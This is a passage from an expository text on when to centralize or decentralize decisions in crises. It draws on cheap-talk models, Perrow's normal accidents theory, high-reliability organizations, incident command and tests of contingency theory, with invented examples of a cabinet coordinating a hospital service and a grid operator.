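The authority in the model gives its full attention to every case, but in practice it may have more cases than it can handle. Suppose both bodies begin at six whenever its answer comes too late, which results in an average loss of 1. At λ = 0.9 and δ = 1, the authority's advantage disappears if more than about 4.5 percent of its answers are late.

The authority is also impartial. Alonso and colleagues say that a moderate bias towards one unit wouldn't change the results qualitatively. The units' knowledge of that bias may matter more, at least when they can prove what they report. Liu and Migrow (2022), in *When does centralization undermine adaptation?*, study managers who must collect information and can disclose it in verifiable form. If the managers are certain how headquarters weights each unit's performance, centralization may always be better.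 A cabinet that wants to centralize could therefore require the operator to submit the meter readings behind its forecast, and could itself publish how it will weigh lost hospital hours against lost grid capacity.

Binding commitments can help a central authority too. In models where the authority can promise in advance exactly how it will use each report, centralization is always at least as good as decentralization, because the authority can promise to reproduce whatever the units would have done by themselves. The cabinet might, for example, promise each body ten evenings a month on which its reported best time counts double. A head who claimed a special need every evening would soon use them up. In the first week of a crisis, though, the units may doubt that the cabinet will keep such a promise.

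The comparison is simplified to one round of messages and two units. More rounds can make other outcomes possible, but theorists had not established which procedure is best, even for simpler models of cheap talk. With four units, the authority would hear four reports, while each head might have to keep track of three other plans.

The order of decisions also matters. If the operator published the power cuts by noon, the hospital wouldn't have to guess, but a biased operator could take advantage of deciding first. Alonso and colleagues consider a version in which one unit hears from the other, makes its decision, and lets the other respond. The leader follows its own conditions more closely because it knows the follower will have to adjust. The follower then exaggerates more in its message to the leader. Under these rules, for any bias above 1/2, centralization is better once the need to coordinate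 is large enough. Decentralization is still better at any given need if the bias is small enough, and it does better when the leader's conditions vary more than the follower's. A noon deadline is therefore safest when the operator's evening conditions are hard to predict and its head cares about the hospital.

In *Organizing to Adapt and Compete*, the same three economists later studied a firm's production decisions (Alonso, Dessein and Matouschek, 2015). They found that a centralized firm can adapt better to local information than a decentralized one, even if lower managers know more about local conditions and conflicts of interest are negligible. Stronger competition in the product market makes adaptation more important, so it can favour centralization. The limit of 17/28 therefore applies to one particular kind of problem, in which two decisions should be close to each other and to local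 conditions.

### Reducing the bias

The bias is fixed in the 2008 model, but real organizations can change it. Before 1918, General Motors (GM) was more or less a collection of independent firms, and its division managers' contracts gave them a share of their own division's profit. Alonso and colleagues quote Alfred Sloan, GM's long-time president and chairman, who recalled that a manager could even act against the corporation's interests to increase that profit.

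Sloan kept the divisions' wide authority and set up committees where they exchanged information. One of these, the General Technical Committee of 1923, brought engineers together but left decisions to their managers. The company also introduced a bonus plan that rewarded people for contributing to both their own division and the whole corporation. Sloan thought the plan did almost as much as the committees to make decentralization work.

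British Petroleum did something similar after its exploration division split into almost fifty semi-autonomous units in the early 1990s. The unit heads at first concentrated on their own results. The company then set up peer groups and began to promote people partly for helping other units. Managers with excellent results who seldom cooperated could stay, but their careers usually stalled.

Both companies changed communication and incentives together, so we can't tell from their histories how much either change achieved alone. In 2008, Alonso and colleagues knew of no statistical study that had tested their predictions, although later research on firms in recessions is relevant to some of them. The prime minister can't redesign careers in a week, but could announce that the cabinet will judge the heads of the hospital service and the grid operator by the same figure, such as the number of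 treatments lost to power cuts.

### When one unit depends more on the other

The hospital probably suffers much more from a mismatch than the operator does. Rantakari's model allows for such differences. He writes the loss of unit *i* as

kᵢ[(1 − rᵢ)(θᵢ − dᵢ)² + rᵢ(dⱼ − dᵢ)²],

where *r* is the unit's dependency, meaning the share of its concern that goes to coordination, and *k* is its overall size. Unlike Alonso and colleagues, he assumes in the main model that each head cares only about their own unit.

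Suppose that each body loses 1 point if it starts an hour from its best time. For an hour's mismatch, the hospital loses 4 points and the operator loses a quarter of a point. Their dependencies are then 0.8 and 0.2. By Rantakari's formulas, if each head sets their own unit's time, the start of the power cut gives 95 percent of the weight to the operator's best time and 5 percent to the hospital's, even if both heads know everything. An authority that wanted the lowest total loss would use 55 and 45 percent.

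The hospital loses out because it needs the match so badly. The operator's head knows the hospital will give way, and the hospital's head can't credibly threaten to begin at a different time.

Rantakari therefore considers two more structures. Under partial centralization, headquarters makes one unit's decision and the other unit's head makes the other. Under directional authority, one unit's head makes both decisions.

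When both units care about local conditions about equally but one depends more on coordination, centralizing the less dependent unit's decision works best. In the example, the emergency authority would decide when the power cut starts and leave the hospital's schedule to the hospital. The weights for the power cut would then be 54 and 46 percent, close to the ideal, and the authority would rely on reports for one decision instead of two. Centralizing the hospital's schedule instead, because the hospital is vulnerable, would weaken its position further.

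The answer is different when local conditions matter very little to the dependent unit. Commercial banks have to reconnect when the payment system restarts, and most probably don't mind whether this happens at seven or at nine. Here it can be best to let the less dependent unit, the central bank, set its own time, and either centralize the commercial banks' decisions or give those to the central bank too. One head then makes both choices, so they match perfectly. But that head ignores the other unit's conditions, so the right to make both decisions should go to the unit for which local conditions matter more.

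If the two units have the same size and dependency, Rantakari's results resemble the earlier ones for strongly biased heads. Decentralization is better when dependency is low and centralization is better when it is higher, and the difference between them is largest at intermediate levels. He also finds that decentralization always beats full centralization if conflicts of interest can be made small enough.

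In Rantakari's model, an equal increase in volatility for both units doesn't change which structure is best, because the relative quality of communication under each one stays the same. Some writers argue instead that volatile conditions call for decentralization. In the model, a unit should get more authority if its conditions become more volatile than the other's. For example, if the outbreak makes the hospital's evenings much harder to predict while the grid remains steady, the hospital should have more say over the timing.

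### When nobody knows which combination works

So far, everyone has known how the two decisions affect the results, and only the local conditions were private. In a new kind of crisis, the bodies may not know which plans work well together until they try them. Suppose the power cut and the hospital's pause can each happen in the morning or the evening, with these results in points.

| | Hospital pauses in the morning | Hospital pauses in the evening |
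|---|---|---|
| **Power cut in the morning** | 6 | 2 |
| **Power cut in the evening** | 2 | 9 |

If both bodies start with the morning, either one would lower the result to 2 by changing alone, so neither changes. Better reports wouldn't help, since neither body knows that a result of 9 is possible. To find it, they have to change both plans together.

The two bodies' plans can also repeatedly fail to match, for example when each body plans around what the other did the day before. If the plans start out mismatched and both bodies change theirs to match on the same day, the plans stay mismatched, even if both heads want the highest total.

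In *Balancing Search and Stability*, Rivkin and Siggelkow (2003) study this conflict between looking for better combinations and keeping good ones. They qualify the common view that firm-wide incentives and capable subordinates make oversight from the top less valuable. In the example, someone who allows only one change at a time would end the back-and-forth, however able and well-meaning the two heads are. A small bias toward one's own unit is therefore a weaker argument for decentralization when people are still searching for better combinations.

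Rivkin and Siggelkow also identify circumstances in which a hierarchy leads to worse performance in the long run. In the table's example, this could happen if an authority reviews each proposal separately and rejects any that lowers the result. It would then keep both bodies in the morning permanently, at 6 points. The authority can avoid this by asking for joint proposals and testing a new combination in one district for a day or two.

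### Estimating the two quantities

The cabinet can't measure λ and δ exactly, but a rough estimate is often enough. To estimate the bias, λ, it can ask how many treatments must be saved at the other body before a head would accept losing one equally important treatment at their own. If the minimum is *x*, λ is x/(1 + x), so a head who requires 1.5 has a λ of 0.6, and one who requires nine has a λ of 0.9. The limit of 17/28 corresponds to an *x* of about 1.55.

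Most heads will say that they consider the other body's needs. Past disputes are better evidence, because they show what each side gave up and what the other gained. It also helps to know what the head's next appointment depends on, and whom the newspapers would blame if a ward lost power and patients had to leave. The other body's staff can say whether this head has ever changed a plan for their sake when nobody was watching.

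To measure the coordination need, somebody should ask the shift managers two separate questions. How much harm would it do to start an hour from your best time if the other body started with you? How much harm would it do to start at your best time if the other body started an hour earlier or later? δ is the second answer divided by the first. If δ is below 0.2 for both bodies, they can keep making their own decisions, whatever their bias. If the two bodies give very different answers, Rantakari's structures are a better guide than the table of limits.

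Past messages can also help show whether the operator exaggerates. Suppose it regularly announced that demand would peak at nine, but the peak came at eight. Measured from a baseline of six, it announced three instead of two, overstating its needs by half. An honest forecaster can also be wrong, so such errors are evidence of exaggeration only if they usually favour the operator.

The cabinet then has to weigh the result against the authority's workload. If a head asks for three treatments in return for one, λ is 0.75, just above the limit of 0.71 when δ is 0.5. The expected loss is then 0.368 if the authority decides and 0.371 if the two units do. If both bodies began at six whenever the authority answered too late, one late answer in about 280 would cancel the authority's advantage.

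## Dividing authority when problems spread fast and unpredictably

In the model of the power cuts, both heads and the authority had time to exchange messages before anyone acted. Some problems spread too fast for that. A software fault may reach half the country's hospitals while a technician waits for the emergency authority to answer the phone, and the official who answers may not understand what the technician describes. Perrow built a theory of accidents around these two difficulties. He developed it from his study of Three Mile Island, a Pennsylvania nuclear plant where much of the reactor core melted in 1979.

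### Signs of tight coupling and interactive complexity

A system is tightly coupled when a change in one part quickly reaches another, with little slack or substitution to stop it. It is interactively complex when its parts affect one another in ways that those in charge did not foresee and cannot readily see. *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow's encyclopedia entry on his theory, lists signs of both, and an inspector can look for most of them before anything goes wrong.

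| What to check | Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | The process cannot wait | Work can stop and start again |
| Sequence | The steps have a fixed order | People can change the order |
| Slack | Little spare stock, equipment or staff | Some to spare |
| Substitutes | Only those the designers provided | People can find others on the spot |

| What to check | Interactive complexity | Linear interaction |
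|---|---|---|
| Links | Parts affect others outside the normal order of work, for example because they stand close together | Parts affect the next step |
| Shared components | One part serves several subsystems | Each subsystem has its own |
| Information | Staff infer the state of the system from indirect readings | Staff can see it directly |

Tight coupling and complexity can occur separately. A dam is tightly coupled, but engineers can understand how it fails. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since another teacher can fill in for an absent one and a dean can reverse a mistaken decision.

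Coupling can also change within days. A hospital with five days of diesel is loosely coupled to the grid, but it becomes tightly coupled once its tanks are empty. The cabinet therefore has to repeat the inspection as stocks run down.

Both conditions were present at Three Mile Island. According to a course review of Perrow's *Normal Accidents*, the emergency pumps started, but they pushed against valves that somebody had closed for maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag hid one of the two lights that might have warned the operators. Then a relief valve stuck open, but a panel light indicated that it was shut, because the light showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close. The valve stayed open for 140 minutes and let out a third of the cooling water. All the failures happened within the first 13 seconds, and Perrow thought the operators could easily have handled any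 one of them on its own.

Perrow called such an event a system accident, in which several failures interact in a way nobody anticipated. He considered these accidents rare. Far more often, a single component fails, and better maintenance or design could have prevented the failure.

### Perrow's dilemma

Perrow argued that the people at the top should make the decisions in a tightly coupled system, because its processes are fast and follow a fixed course, and only they have a complete view. In a complex system, only the operators close to the work can make sense of small failures that combine unexpectedly, so they should decide. A system that is both tightly coupled and complex would have to be centralized and decentralized at the same time, which Perrow considered difficult and perhaps impossible.

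| | Linear interaction | Interactive complexity |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Centralize (dams) | Conflicting demands (nuclear plants) |
| **Loose coupling** | Either can work (most manufacturing) | Decentralize (universities) |

He found that risky systems were usually too centralized because designers and managers prefer centralization, though he granted that an immediate response from the centre had advantages. The only clear solution he saw was to redesign the system and accept lower efficiency. In *Organizing to Reduce the Vulnerabilities of Complexity* (1999), he proposed splitting complex, tightly coupled systems into units joined by monitored links.

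Both halves of the argument depend on assumptions that may be false. Tight coupling is a reason to centralize decisions only if the people at the centre can learn what is happening and respond before the problem spreads. The faster it spreads, the less likely they are to do so in time.

Complexity is a reason to let operators decide only if they understand the situation better than a central authority would. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training and made things worse. Perrow credits somebody who arrived about two hours into the accident with the insight that saved the rest of the core. The newcomer had not spent those two hours fitting every reading to an early guess. This suggests that operators in a complex system need someone who comes to the problem fresh, as well as the authority to decide.

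### Organizations that change their pattern of authority

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, thought that some organizations ran hazardous technology almost without serious failures, which Perrow considered nearly impossible. They called these high-reliability organizations. According to *High reliability organizations*, a blog post on the debate, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought these researchers shared the assumption that good design and management can compensate for human weaknesses.

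*Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (La Porte and Consolini, 1991; reprinted in Boin's *Crisis Management*, 2008) describes American air traffic control and flight operations on navy aircraft carriers. Controllers handled aircraft more than 75 million times a year for five years without a midair collision between two planes under positive radar control. On a carrier, planes land 50 to 60 seconds apart, and a six-month deployment typically includes over 10,000 landings without an accident on deck.

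During their fieldwork, La Porte and Consolini saw the same people work under three patterns of authority. In quiet periods, people followed rank and written procedures. When traffic grew heavy, authority moved to whoever had the relevant skill. Senior enlisted sailors advised commanders and steered lieutenants. Colleagues coming off a break gathered around a controller with up to 25 planes on the screen to watch for trouble, mostly asking questions instead of giving instructions. The supervisor stayed in the background.

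The third pattern was for emergencies, when everyone carried out a part they had rehearsed. If the computers failed, for example, controllers gained time to sort out the traffic by telling pilots to fly in circles.

Karl Weick, an American organizational psychologist, explained in a 1987 article how local decisions can fit together without orders. The centre first sets the premises for those decisions, such as what matters most, how to read a situation and which response suits it. People learn these premises through training and a shared culture until those in different places would make the same choice. The centre can then leave the decisions to them.

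This approach is only as reliable as its premises. The operators at Three Mile Island reduced the flow of emergency cooling water because they had been trained to. If everyone in an organization shares a wrong premise, they will all make the same mistake at once.

### Were these systems tightly coupled?

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) doubt that the Berkeley group studied the right kind of system. They argue that air traffic control is safe because its designers deliberately decoupled it, dividing the airspace into sectors, limiting what passes between them, and keeping planes far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake. An aircraft carrier can delay landings or send planes elsewhere, at least in peacetime, when the researchers were on board.

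Dulac and colleagues also deny that these systems were interactively complex. La Porte and Consolini had reported that people in them "know almost everything technical about what they are doing", and interactive complexity consists largely in lacking that knowledge.

The Berkeley evidence itself supports the objection. Controllers can tell pilots to circle only because the planes have spare fuel and the sky has spare room, which are both forms of slack. Perrow, too, thought that separation rules and narrow routes had made air traffic somewhat less tightly coupled.

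*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes Perrow on similar grounds. He gave each industry a single position on his chart, although plants in the same industry can have very different coupling depending on their design. For instance, he classed space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers use conservative, loosely coupled designs. The paper also quotes a footnote in which Perrow admits that he may have inferred some systems' coupling from how often they had accidents. If he did, his theory can't explain those accidents, because he used them to classify the systems.

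Despite these objections, Perrow's dilemma still describes two real and conflicting needs. The claim that no organization can meet both is less convincing, because La Porte and Consolini saw people change their pattern of authority within hours. But the technology they studied was well understood and allowed some delay, so their evidence from carriers and control towers doesn't show that the same practice would have worked at Three Mile Island.

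Leveson and colleagues recommend classifying systems by their design features instead of by industry. The cabinet can go further and classify individual decisions. The decision to disconnect a hospital from a failing network may have to be made in minutes, while a decision about next month's operations can wait for weeks, so the health system as a whole is neither tightly nor loosely coupled.

### Comparing the spread of a problem with the speed of an answer

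For each decision, the cabinet can compare two times. One is how long the problem takes to reach another place where it would do serious harm, counted from the moment somebody notices it. The other is how long the centre needs to respond:

response time = reporting + waiting and deciding at the centre + sending and carrying out the order.

If a problem spreads faster than people can respond, central approval comes too late, however wise the decision-makers are. A joint decision by two bodies can also come too late, because reaching a colleague and agreeing take time.

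An average response time slightly below the spread time isn't good enough, because many answers take longer than average. Under the assumptions of the earlier queue formula, the share of answers that come too late is

e^(−d/m),

where *m* is the average time a question spends at the centre and *d* is the time available for it there, after subtracting reporting and carrying out the order.

| Time available, compared with the centre's average | Answers that come too late |
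|---|---|
| The same | 37% |
| Twice as long | 14% |
| Three times as long | 5% |
| Five times as long | 0.7% |

Suppose a problem takes four hours to spread, and reporting it and carrying out the order take half an hour each, which leaves the centre three hours to decide. If the centre takes an hour on average, 5 percent of its answers come too late. If its load rises from 80 to 90 percent of capacity, the average doubles to two hours and the late share rises to 22 percent. In the earlier example of two strongly biased heads, the authority lost its advantage when more than about 4.5 percent of its answers were late. A decision that passes the test on a quiet day may therefore fail it during a crisis.

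The next table applies the test to decisions from the four emergencies, with invented times and a centre that usually responds within an hour.

| Decision | Time before the problem spreads | Who has time to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting demand when the grid is about to collapse | Seconds | Automatic equipment, with settings chosen beforehand |
| Disconnecting a hospital from the shared records network | 20 minutes | The hospital's technician, under a preset rule |
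| Changing this evening's power cuts | Six hours | The two bodies or the authority |
| Closing the schools | Several days | Anyone |

The last two rows show only that the central authority has time to decide. Whether it would also choose better depends on how the decisions are linked, how biased the heads are and how much work it has.

### A case for preset local authority

Suppose faulty software is spreading through the network on which hospitals exchange records, and the number of hospitals with damaged records doubles every 20 minutes. A technician at the first hospital sees a warning. Reporting it takes 10 minutes, getting an answer takes 40, and carrying out an order to disconnect the hospital takes another 10. By then the fault has reached eight hospitals. A technician who may disconnect the hospital without asking can do it in five minutes, before the fault reaches a second one.

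If every hospital with damaged records has to postpone 100 treatments, waiting for approval leads to 700 more postponements across the country. But technicians will sometimes act on a false alarm, and an unnecessary disconnection might postpone 20 treatments. If one of ten warnings is real, local authority leads to 9 × 20 + 100, or 280, postponements. Central approval leads to 800, even if the central authority recognizes every false alarm. Local authority results in fewer postponements as long as there are fewer than 35 false alarms for each real fault.

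The central authority should still set the rules for disconnection in advance, although Perrow's argument implies that it should also make the decision itself, because the coupling here is very tight. It chooses which warning justifies disconnection, what exactly the technician may do, and whom the technician must tell. If false alarms become too frequent, it can require a second warning sign. The authority or a joint group can decide when to reconnect, because waiting a few hours does limited harm, while a hospital that reconnects too early can damage the others' records again.

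A similar rule on aircraft carriers lets even the lowest-ranking sailor abort a landing, because there is no time to ask up the chain of command. Dulac and colleagues point out that the sailor can stop a landing but can't order one, and both the abort and the conditions for it are simple.

A local stop is less safe when it shifts the problem elsewhere. If an overloaded power line disconnects itself, its current moves to the neighbouring lines and may overload them too. Where parts are linked this way, engineers have to work out beforehand how all the local responses will combine.

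The harm from a false alarm can also outweigh the need for speed. *Crisis Decision Making* ('t Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin, 1993, reprinted in Boin's volume) describes how American presidents since Eisenhower authorized some military commanders to launch a nuclear counterattack if a first strike had disabled Washington. Central approval could not have come in time after such a strike, but under this arrangement one false alarm could have started the war it was meant to deter.

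### A blowout at sea

SINTEF's *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations* gives a timed account of a crisis on Snorre A, a Norwegian oil platform operated by Statoil. On 28 November 2004, workers there were losing control of a well. Under Statoil's existing plan for unexpected crises, the power to decide passed from the operations unit on land to the platform manager when he activated the crisis organization.

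The manager called an emergency meeting at 19:05. About 25 minutes later he stopped all production but kept the main power running. Between 20:58 and 22:05, 141 of the 216 people on board left. Gas alarms went off outside at 21:20, and the crew discovered gas bubbling up in the sea. The managers then shut down the main power to keep the gas from igniting. Throughout, the manager reported to an emergency centre on land but did not need its approval for each step. Nobody was physically injured.

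The case also shows how hard it is to recognize a complex failure from close by. At 19:14 a detector had found gas in the cooling water of another part of the platform. The crew took it for an internal leak and blocked the detector to keep it from cutting the main power. We can't tell how much the local authority contributed to the good outcome, because there was no second platform under central command to compare it with.

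The mistakes that led to the blowout came from decisions that didn't have to be made quickly. Planners changed the procedure in October, then cancelled the final risk review because the drilling rig was ready two days early and they didn't want it to stand idle. There was plenty of time to hold the review, though nobody knows whether it would have found the errors.

Dulac and colleagues use the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987 to warn against uncoordinated local decisions. The people who designed the ship, planned the harbour, scheduled the traffic and handled the cargo did not know how their choices would combine. But according to 't Hart and colleagues, once the ferry was in trouble, the masters of nearby ships improvised the rescue, and the master of the largest vessel coordinated it. There had been enough time for somebody to review the design and scheduling decisions together, but there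 was too little time for such a review during the rescue.

### How incident command works

Most problems in the four emergencies develop more slowly than a network failure but faster than the design of a ship. For these problems, many agencies use incident command, a way of organizing people who may never have worked together. Fire agencies in California developed it in the 1970s after struggling to work together during wildfires. The organization grows in steps.

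1. The first qualified person at the scene takes command, whatever their rank. A more senior officer who arrives later can take over after a briefing.
2. The commander sets objectives for the next period, often 12 or 24 hours, and everyone works from one plan.
3. As more people arrive, the commander adds sections for operations, planning, supplies and finance. A small incident may need none of them, and the commander closes them again as the work shrinks.
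4. Each supervisor directs roughly three to seven people, ideally about five. When a group grows beyond that, the supervisor splits it.
5. Supervisors choose their own tactics as long as these serve the objectives. They refer upward only what they can't resolve.
6. If several agencies have legal responsibility, their commanders form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives. Each agency keeps authority over its own staff.

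If each supervisor directs five people, two levels of supervisors below the commander are enough to direct 125 workers, and the commander still deals with only five people. The centre handles few questions because it sets objectives and leaves the methods to others, much as Galbraith recommended with targets.

During the power cuts, the hospital service and the grid operator could each name a commander. The commanders might agree that no ward with patients on ventilators would go without power for more than five minutes that night. The operator's crews would decide which switches to use, and the hospital's technicians would decide where to put the portable generators. If a generator failed, the technicians and the crews would try to solve the problem together before calling either commander.

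Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts (2001), in *The Incident Command System*, studied how this works in a large American fire department, using interviews, observation and documents. They found that the department's flexibility came from several habits. Officers built up the structure as they needed it, and people moved between roles. Authority could shift informally to somebody with the right expertise while the formal ranks stayed the same. If an approach failed, officers could pull back, reorganize and try another. Firefighters could improvise and even depart from standard procedures, but only within limits and to serve the objectives. They also worked hard to maintain a shared understanding of the incident.

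Firefighters in one department share the same training and trust the same ranks, unlike the staff of a hospital service and a central bank. Donald Moynihan's *The Network Governance of Crisis Response* (2009) examines incident command in several American emergencies that involved many organizations, including Hurricane Katrina. The system is formally a strict hierarchy, but in practice its members shared authority and sometimes fought over it. Coordination became harder as more organizations joined, and members had to rely on trust for much of what formal control could not achieve.

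Neither study compared incident command with another arrangement for the same emergency, so they are more useful for understanding how the system works than for judging how well it works. Moynihan's findings do give the cabinet a reason to introduce the commanders of the four bodies to one another before they have to agree on anything. 't Hart and colleagues expect agencies to put their rivalries aside when they think they have minutes or hours to respond, and to resume them when they think they have longer. A unified command that works well at first may therefore need more attention a few days later.

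### Taking control and handing it back

Incident command settles who is in charge for hours at a time, but in some work control has to change hands within minutes. For *Dynamic Delegation* (2006), Katherine Klein, Jonathan Ziegert and colleagues observed and interviewed the staff of an American trauma centre, where teams treat badly injured patients. The teams' membership changed constantly, and they had to train beginners while they worked.

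A senior surgeon would leave the treatment to a junior doctor, watch, take over when necessary, and hand control back once the danger had passed. Klein and colleagues call this dynamic delegation. Senior doctors were more likely to step in when the patient's condition was serious or unusual, and when they had less confidence in the junior doctor. The hierarchy remained clear, so nobody had to argue about who could take over. Klein and colleagues concluded that the practice helped teams perform reliably and helped junior doctors learn, but they did not compare these teams with teams that worked differently.

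The arrangement avoids part of Perrow's dilemma, because the person with the wider view stands next to the person doing the work and can quickly see what is happening and give an order. A prime minister in the capital can't do either as quickly. By the time a prime minister understands why a substation crew chose one switch, the crew has moved on. The cabinet could instead place senior people where the work is done and give them the right to intervene. For example, it could put an experienced engineer in the grid control room.

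Handing control back is the step officials are most likely to forget. A surgeon with another patient waiting has a reason to give up control, but a minister may keep it for fear of looking indifferent. An authority that takes over a decision should state the condition for returning it, such as two days without a new fault.

### Centralizing by reflex

People often centralize in a crisis without first asking whether it would help. In *Threat-Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior* (1981), Barry Staw, Lance Sandelands and Jane Dutton argued that people under threat, whether as individuals, groups or organizations, take in less information, fall back on responses they know well, and concentrate control in fewer hands. This can help if the threat resembles earlier ones, because the familiar response is probably right, but in a new situation it makes people repeat what no longer works.

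Xue (2022), in *The power dynamics of crisis decision-making teams*, considers two ways power could become concentrated, either around the leader or around an expert. Either way, fewer people are left to notice a mistake, but the expert at least knows one part of the problem well.

The cabinet's staff can look for signs of threat rigidity in the minutes of meetings. They can check whether fewer people speak each day, whether anybody has proposed a second option, whether the plan was written for a different kind of emergency, and when a minister last heard news that contradicted it. A smaller meeting may simply be more efficient, so a drop in attendance matters most when unwelcome reports also stop arriving.

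'T Hart, Rosenthal and Kouzmin examined what they call the centralization thesis, the widespread view that governments respond to crises by concentrating decisions at the top. They found support for it in emergency laws, police doctrine and studies of international crises, but they also collected many cases in which governments responded differently. The most relevant case involved two simultaneous crises. In December 1975, South Moluccan militants had held a Dutch train for two days and killed two hostages when sympathizers seized the Indonesian consulate in Amsterdam. Official plans called for national control of both crises, but the ministers' crisis centre was under such pressure that the mayor of Amsterdam took a prominent role in handling the consulate seizure.

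By contrast, police at the Heysel Stadium in Brussels in 1985 kept to their chain of command as violence between British and Italian football supporters escalated over 25 minutes. Several officers saw how serious it was becoming, but their instructions were vague, they couldn't reach their commander, and the rules did not let them contact his superiors directly. Thirty-nine people died. A rule allowing the officers to act on their own might not have prevented the deaths, but it would have given them the chance to try.

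That evening, the Belgian interior minister left the decision about whether to play the match to officials at the stadium, because they could judge the situation better. He promised to take responsibility for whatever they decided. The press and parliament attacked him for it. Leaders who expect such criticism have a reason to take charge even when they know less than the people at the scene.

['t Hart](#) and his co-authors selected cases that contradict the usual view, so they don't show how often decentralization succeeds. Some of the cases went badly. Operators also improvised at Three Mile Island and at the Bhopal chemical plant in India without preventing disaster, and police who lost contact with their commanders during riots sometimes used excessive force. Leaving decisions to local staff without preparing them is a weaker arrangement than the hospital technician's preset rule.

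A new approval step is a sign of reflexive centralization if nobody can name a decision it improved. If the authority's log shows that it approved 98 of the last 100 proposals unchanged, the cabinet should ask whether the two changes justified delaying all 100. The threat of review may also have improved the proposals, so the cabinet could try dropping the step for a week and checking a sample afterwards.

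### Switching structures midway

A cabinet that has chosen the wrong structure may want to change it during the crisis. *Asymmetry in Structural Adaptation*, by John Hollenbeck, Aleksander Ellis and colleagues (2011), tested the effects of such a change by altering the decision-making structure of 93 four-person teams partway through a simulated command-and-control task.

Teams that switched from decentralized to centralized decisions adapted poorly and had more difficulty than teams that switched the other way. The newly centralized teams became less adaptable, as one would expect, but didn't gain the efficiency that should come with a central structure. Comparing only teams with stable structures would not have revealed this.

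This gives the cabinet a reason to centralize from the start any decision that it will probably have to centralize later. It does not justify centralizing everything as a precaution, because centralizing a decision that fails the time test on the first day does harm immediately. Four national bodies may also behave differently from four people in a simulation, because their staff may keep old habits longer or have more experience with changes of command.

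Controllers and carrier crews change their pattern of authority several times a day. They have practised each pattern, and everyone recognizes the signal for the change. The teams in the experiment had to learn a new structure while using it. Practice probably explains much of the apparent contradiction between the two studies, though neither isolates its effect.

If the cabinet has to switch without rehearsal, it should say exactly when the change takes effect and who will finish the decisions already under way. Problems with the switch usually show within a day, when two people answer the same question differently or each thinks the other has answered it. For example, the grid operator may stop deciding on the evening's power cuts because the authority has taken over, while the authority is still waiting for the operator's proposal.

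## Testing whether the rules predict performance

Most of the cabinet's rules so far come from arguments, mathematical models and single cases. Researchers have also tested two separate claims of contingency theory on larger samples. The adoption claim is that organizations tend to adopt the structure recommended for their kind of work. The performance claim is that organizations with the recommended structure get better results than those without it.

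Evidence that organizations adopt the structure recommended for their tasks is easier to collect, but it doesn't show that the structure improves performance. A hospital may hold daily coordination meetings because other hospitals do, or because a regulator likes them, without treating patients any better. If every organization had the recommended structure, nobody could test whether it improves performance, because there would be no mismatched organizations to compare them with.

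### What a test of fit has to show

A researcher could score the care that emergency departments give, then sort the departments by how predictable their patients are and how their staff coordinate.

| | Predictable patients | Unpredictable patients |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff follow rules** | 80 | 60 |
| **Staff consult one another** | 70 | 75 |

These invented scores would support the theory, because each way of coordinating does better in the conditions where the theory recommends it. If consulting had scored higher in both columns, the researcher would have evidence that consulting is better in general, but no evidence of fit.

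The same scores follow from a formula that also covers cases in between:

score = 80 − 10D − 20U + 25DU.

D runs from 0 (rules) to 1 (consulting), and U runs from 0 (predictable patients) to 1 (unpredictable patients). Moving from rules to consulting changes the score by −10 + 25U, so consulting improves the score only when U is above 0.4 and lowers it when U is below 0.4. A strong version of the theory holds only if such a crossing point falls within the conditions that organizations face. A weaker version requires only that consulting becomes more useful as uncertainty rises.

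### Which structures organizations adopt

Some of the best evidence for adoption comes from public employment offices. *A Task Contingent Model of Work-Unit Structure* (Van de Ven and Delbecq, 1974) sorted work units by how difficult and variable their tasks were. Data on 120 units in a large agency supported the prediction that units with different tasks would have different structures.

*Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig, 1976) then studied coordination in 197 units of such an agency. It used questionnaires to measure how uncertain the work was, how much people depended on one another, and how often they relied on rules, plans, superiors, colleagues and meetings. Units with more uncertain work used rules and plans less, and direct contact and meetings more. Where people depended on one another more, they added meetings and direct contact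 without giving up the simpler methods, much as Thompson's scale implies.

The study covers a single agency, relies on people's descriptions of their own work, and has no measure of performance. The cabinet can infer that staff who face uncertain work tend to start talking to one another, but not that the talking improves results.

### Hospitals, brokers and factories

Linda Argote measured results in 30 emergency units for *Input Uncertainty and Organizational Coordination in Hospital Emergency Units* (1982). She compared the uncertainty in each unit's mix of patients with how the staff coordinated and how promptly and well they treated people. Rules and other arrangements made in advance contributed more to good results when uncertainty was low, while coordination on the spot contributed more when it was high. This supports the performance claim, although the sample is small and staff in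 a well-run unit may find it easier to coordinate in the way that suits their patients.

*Coordinating Mechanisms in Care Provider Groups* (Gittell, 2002), a later study of patient care, tested how routines, team meetings and boundary spanners (people whose job is to connect groups) affect performance. Gittell found that routines worked by improving communication and relationships among the staff, as meetings and boundary spanners did, whereas design theorists had expected routines to replace interaction. A cabinet that issues a rule about power cuts should therefore not assume that the hospital and the grid operator no longer need to talk.

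Johannes Pennings reported a much less favourable result in *The Relevance of the Structural-Contingency Model for Organizational Effectiveness* (1975). He studied 40 branch offices of an American brokerage firm, measuring their markets, their structure, and their effectiveness, from sales to morale. Some features of structure were associated with effectiveness, but whether the structure suited the market made little difference. The main weakness is that all 40 offices belonged to one firm and did the same work, so their conditions may have been too alike to test whether fit matters.

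In *Problems with Contingency Theory* (1981), Claudia Bird Schoonhoven examined the surgical suites of 17 hospitals. She measured effectiveness by comparing deaths and severe complications after surgery with the number expected from the patients' condition. Effectiveness depended on the combination of uncertainty and structure, but less simply than theorists had assumed. Some changes in structure that helped at one level of uncertainty did harm at another, as in the formula above. Schoonhoven complained that theorists had rarely said where such a reversal should occur, or even what shape the relationship should have. Her own estimates are uncertain because 17 hospitals are very few for estimating a curve.

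Lex Donaldson, an organization theorist who defended contingency theory for decades, thought that weak results often came from weak tests. In *The Contingency Theory of Organizations* (2001), he pointed out that a measure of fit combines a measure of structure with a measure of the task, and both contain errors. If the two measures are equally reliable and equally spread out, the reliability of the difference between them is

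(r − c)/(1 − c),

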